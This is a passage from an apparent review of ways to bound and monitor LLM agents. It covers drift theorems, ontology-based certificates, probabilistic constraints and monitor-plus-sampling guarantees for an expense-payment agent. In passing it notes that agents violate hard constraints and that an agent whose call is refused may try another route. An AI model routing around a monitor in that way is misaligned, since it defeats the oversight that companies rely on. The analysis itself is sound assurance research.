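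The main theorem concerns drift, a score between 0 and 1 that combines the share of violated constraints with the difference between the agent's recent actions and a reference period. Bhardwaj assumes that drift follows an Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process, a standard model of a quantity that random shocks disturb and a steady force pulls back. Average drift then settles at α/γ, where α is the natural rate of drift and γ is the strength of the correction. The mathematics is standard, but the assumption that a language-model agent behaves this way needs evidence. The corollary that average drift stays below 1 when γ exceeds α adds little, since the score cannot exceed 1 by definition.

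Low drift doesn't rule out serious breaches. With the default weights, one violated constraint out of twenty raises the score by 0.03 at that step, whether the constraint concerns tone or an unauthorised payment.

Bhardwaj tested the software on 200 scenarios with seven models, in 1,980 sessions. Agents with contracts detected between 5.2 and 6.8 soft violations per session that agents without contracts missed, which is unsurprising if the agents without contracts had no way to check for violations. Drift stayed below 0.27. Compliance with hard constraints ranged from 88 to 100 per cent, and the lower end is far from a hard guarantee. Recovery succeeded in every case for the most capable models, but in as few as 17 per cent of cases for the weakest.

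The paper also derives a bound for two agents in sequence by multiplying the success probabilities of both agents and the handover. This assumes that their failures are independent, which the follow-up study found to be badly wrong. Bhardwaj and colleagues replaced it with a calculation that considers every pattern of joint failure compatible with the data. For a group of four agents, the calculation guaranteed that all four succeed in at least 25 per cent of tasks when it used data on single agents and pairs, and in at least 41 per cent when data on groups of three were added. All four had succeeded in 53 per cent of the 717 tasks. Counting those joint successes would give a lower bound of about 50 per cent, so a company that can run the complete process should count them instead.

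### Certificates built from an enterprise ontology

Tuan and Sanyal begin with an ontology, a formal description of the roles, concepts and regulations in an industry. They use it to derive an agent's "operational envelope": the actions it may take, the subjects it may deal with, the conditions that must always hold, the regulations that apply and its level of autonomy. An agent that checks for money laundering, for instance, may report a suspicious transaction but not approve a loan. A trace stays within the envelope if every step does, so staying within it is a safety property, and a monitor could enforce the parts it can observe.

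The paper defines the envelope but proves no theorem about an agent that has one. It proposes, but does not run, a probabilistic form of model checking for traces up to a fixed length. It does test a way of writing test scenarios. A language model generates the scenarios from the ontology, and another call to a language model judges the agent's answers. The agent receives a certificate if it passes at least 95 per cent of the scenarios. Between 80 and 95 per cent, a person decides.

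Such a pass rate doesn't estimate reliability in use, because the scenarios aren't a random sample of real cases. It also averages over rules of very different importance, so an agent could fail every scenario about one prohibition and still pass overall. Tuan and Sanyal call the thresholds illustrative, and no agent in their pilot reached the upper one.

The pilot compared four ways of generating scenarios, with 1,800 scenarios and a checklist of 125 legal requirements from finance, insurance and healthcare:

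| Source of the scenarios | Requirements covered (%) | Planted faults exposed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| role and industry only | 41 | 48 |
| invented user types | 33 | 53 |
| text extracts from the ontology | 45 | 57 |
| structured ontology | 48 | 40 |

The structured ontology covered significantly more requirements than the invented user types, but not significantly more than the other two. The differences in exposed faults were not significant. Even the best result is far below the 95 per cent coverage that a certificate is supposed to require. The paper discloses that one author founded the company that develops the platform, and that the same person designed both the ontology and the checklist.

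### Constraints for a share of the cases

Some business rules are themselves statistical. A finance department might require that, in at least 90 per cent of cases, the handler returns a claim no more than once, knowing that a few travellers will need more attempts. Probabilistic Declare expresses such rules by attaching a probability to an ordinary Declare constraint or temporal formula. Leemans and colleagues show how to check whether a stochastic process model complies with them.

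If the handler returns each submission with probability 0.3, independently of earlier rounds, 9 per cent of claims come back at least twice and the process complies. At a probability of 0.35, the share rises to 12 per cent and the process no longer complies.

Under ordinary Declare, a claim that comes back twice violates the rule, and a monitor could block the second return. No single claim can violate the probabilistic version, so a monitor has no reason to block anything, and a breach can be detected only from many claims. The rule also provides no guarantee for any particular traveller, because the same few people's claims could make up the entire 10 per cent every month, for example if the agent can't read receipts in their language.

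Probabilistic constraints can conflict with each other in ways that checking individual traces would not reveal. Suppose no claim may be both audited and paid, and the department expects 90 per cent of claims to be paid. At most 10 per cent can then be audited, so a further requirement to audit 15 per cent would make the specification inconsistent.

### One claim from a hard rule and a sample

A company can combine a monitor with a statistical bound, as long as it states separately what each one covers. For the expense agent, the combined claim might be:

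If all payment calls pass through the monitor and the approval records are correct, then in every case the company pays a claim at most once, only after approval, and never more than 500 euros. With 95 per cent confidence, at most 0.1 per cent of claims end in a wrong payment, if they resemble the 3,000 test claims and the same system handles them.

The two parts limit the damage only when used together. Among a million such claims, the expected number of wrong payments is at most 1,000, and each costs at most 500 euros, so the expected loss is at most 500,000 euros. This limit holds with the same 95 per cent confidence as the sample result, and the actual loss can be higher by chance. If the company wants an absolute limit, the monitor can also cap the total paid per month, though this would delay some legitimate claims.

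The 3,000 test runs must include the monitor, because an agent whose call has been refused may try something else, and that second attempt can be worse or better than anything it does without a monitor. Bhardwaj and colleagues also keep evidence that forbidden actions are blocked separate from evidence of a high success rate, because neither implies the other. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (2026) builds a similar separation into its contracts. The contracts describe a class of acceptable outcomes, including handing the case to someone else, and companies can keep limits that several contracts share in a separate, versioned document.

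If a language model supplies the monitor's facts, for example by deciding whether an email counts as an approval, the first part of the claim also becomes statistical. The contracts of Xiao and colleagues help because they record failed assumptions about the environment separately from violations by the agent. Where the monitor can observe such failures, the company can count them and bound their frequency too.

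When the provider updates the model, the second part lapses until the company has tested the new version. The first part remains valid because the monitor applies the same rules to any calls the new model makes.
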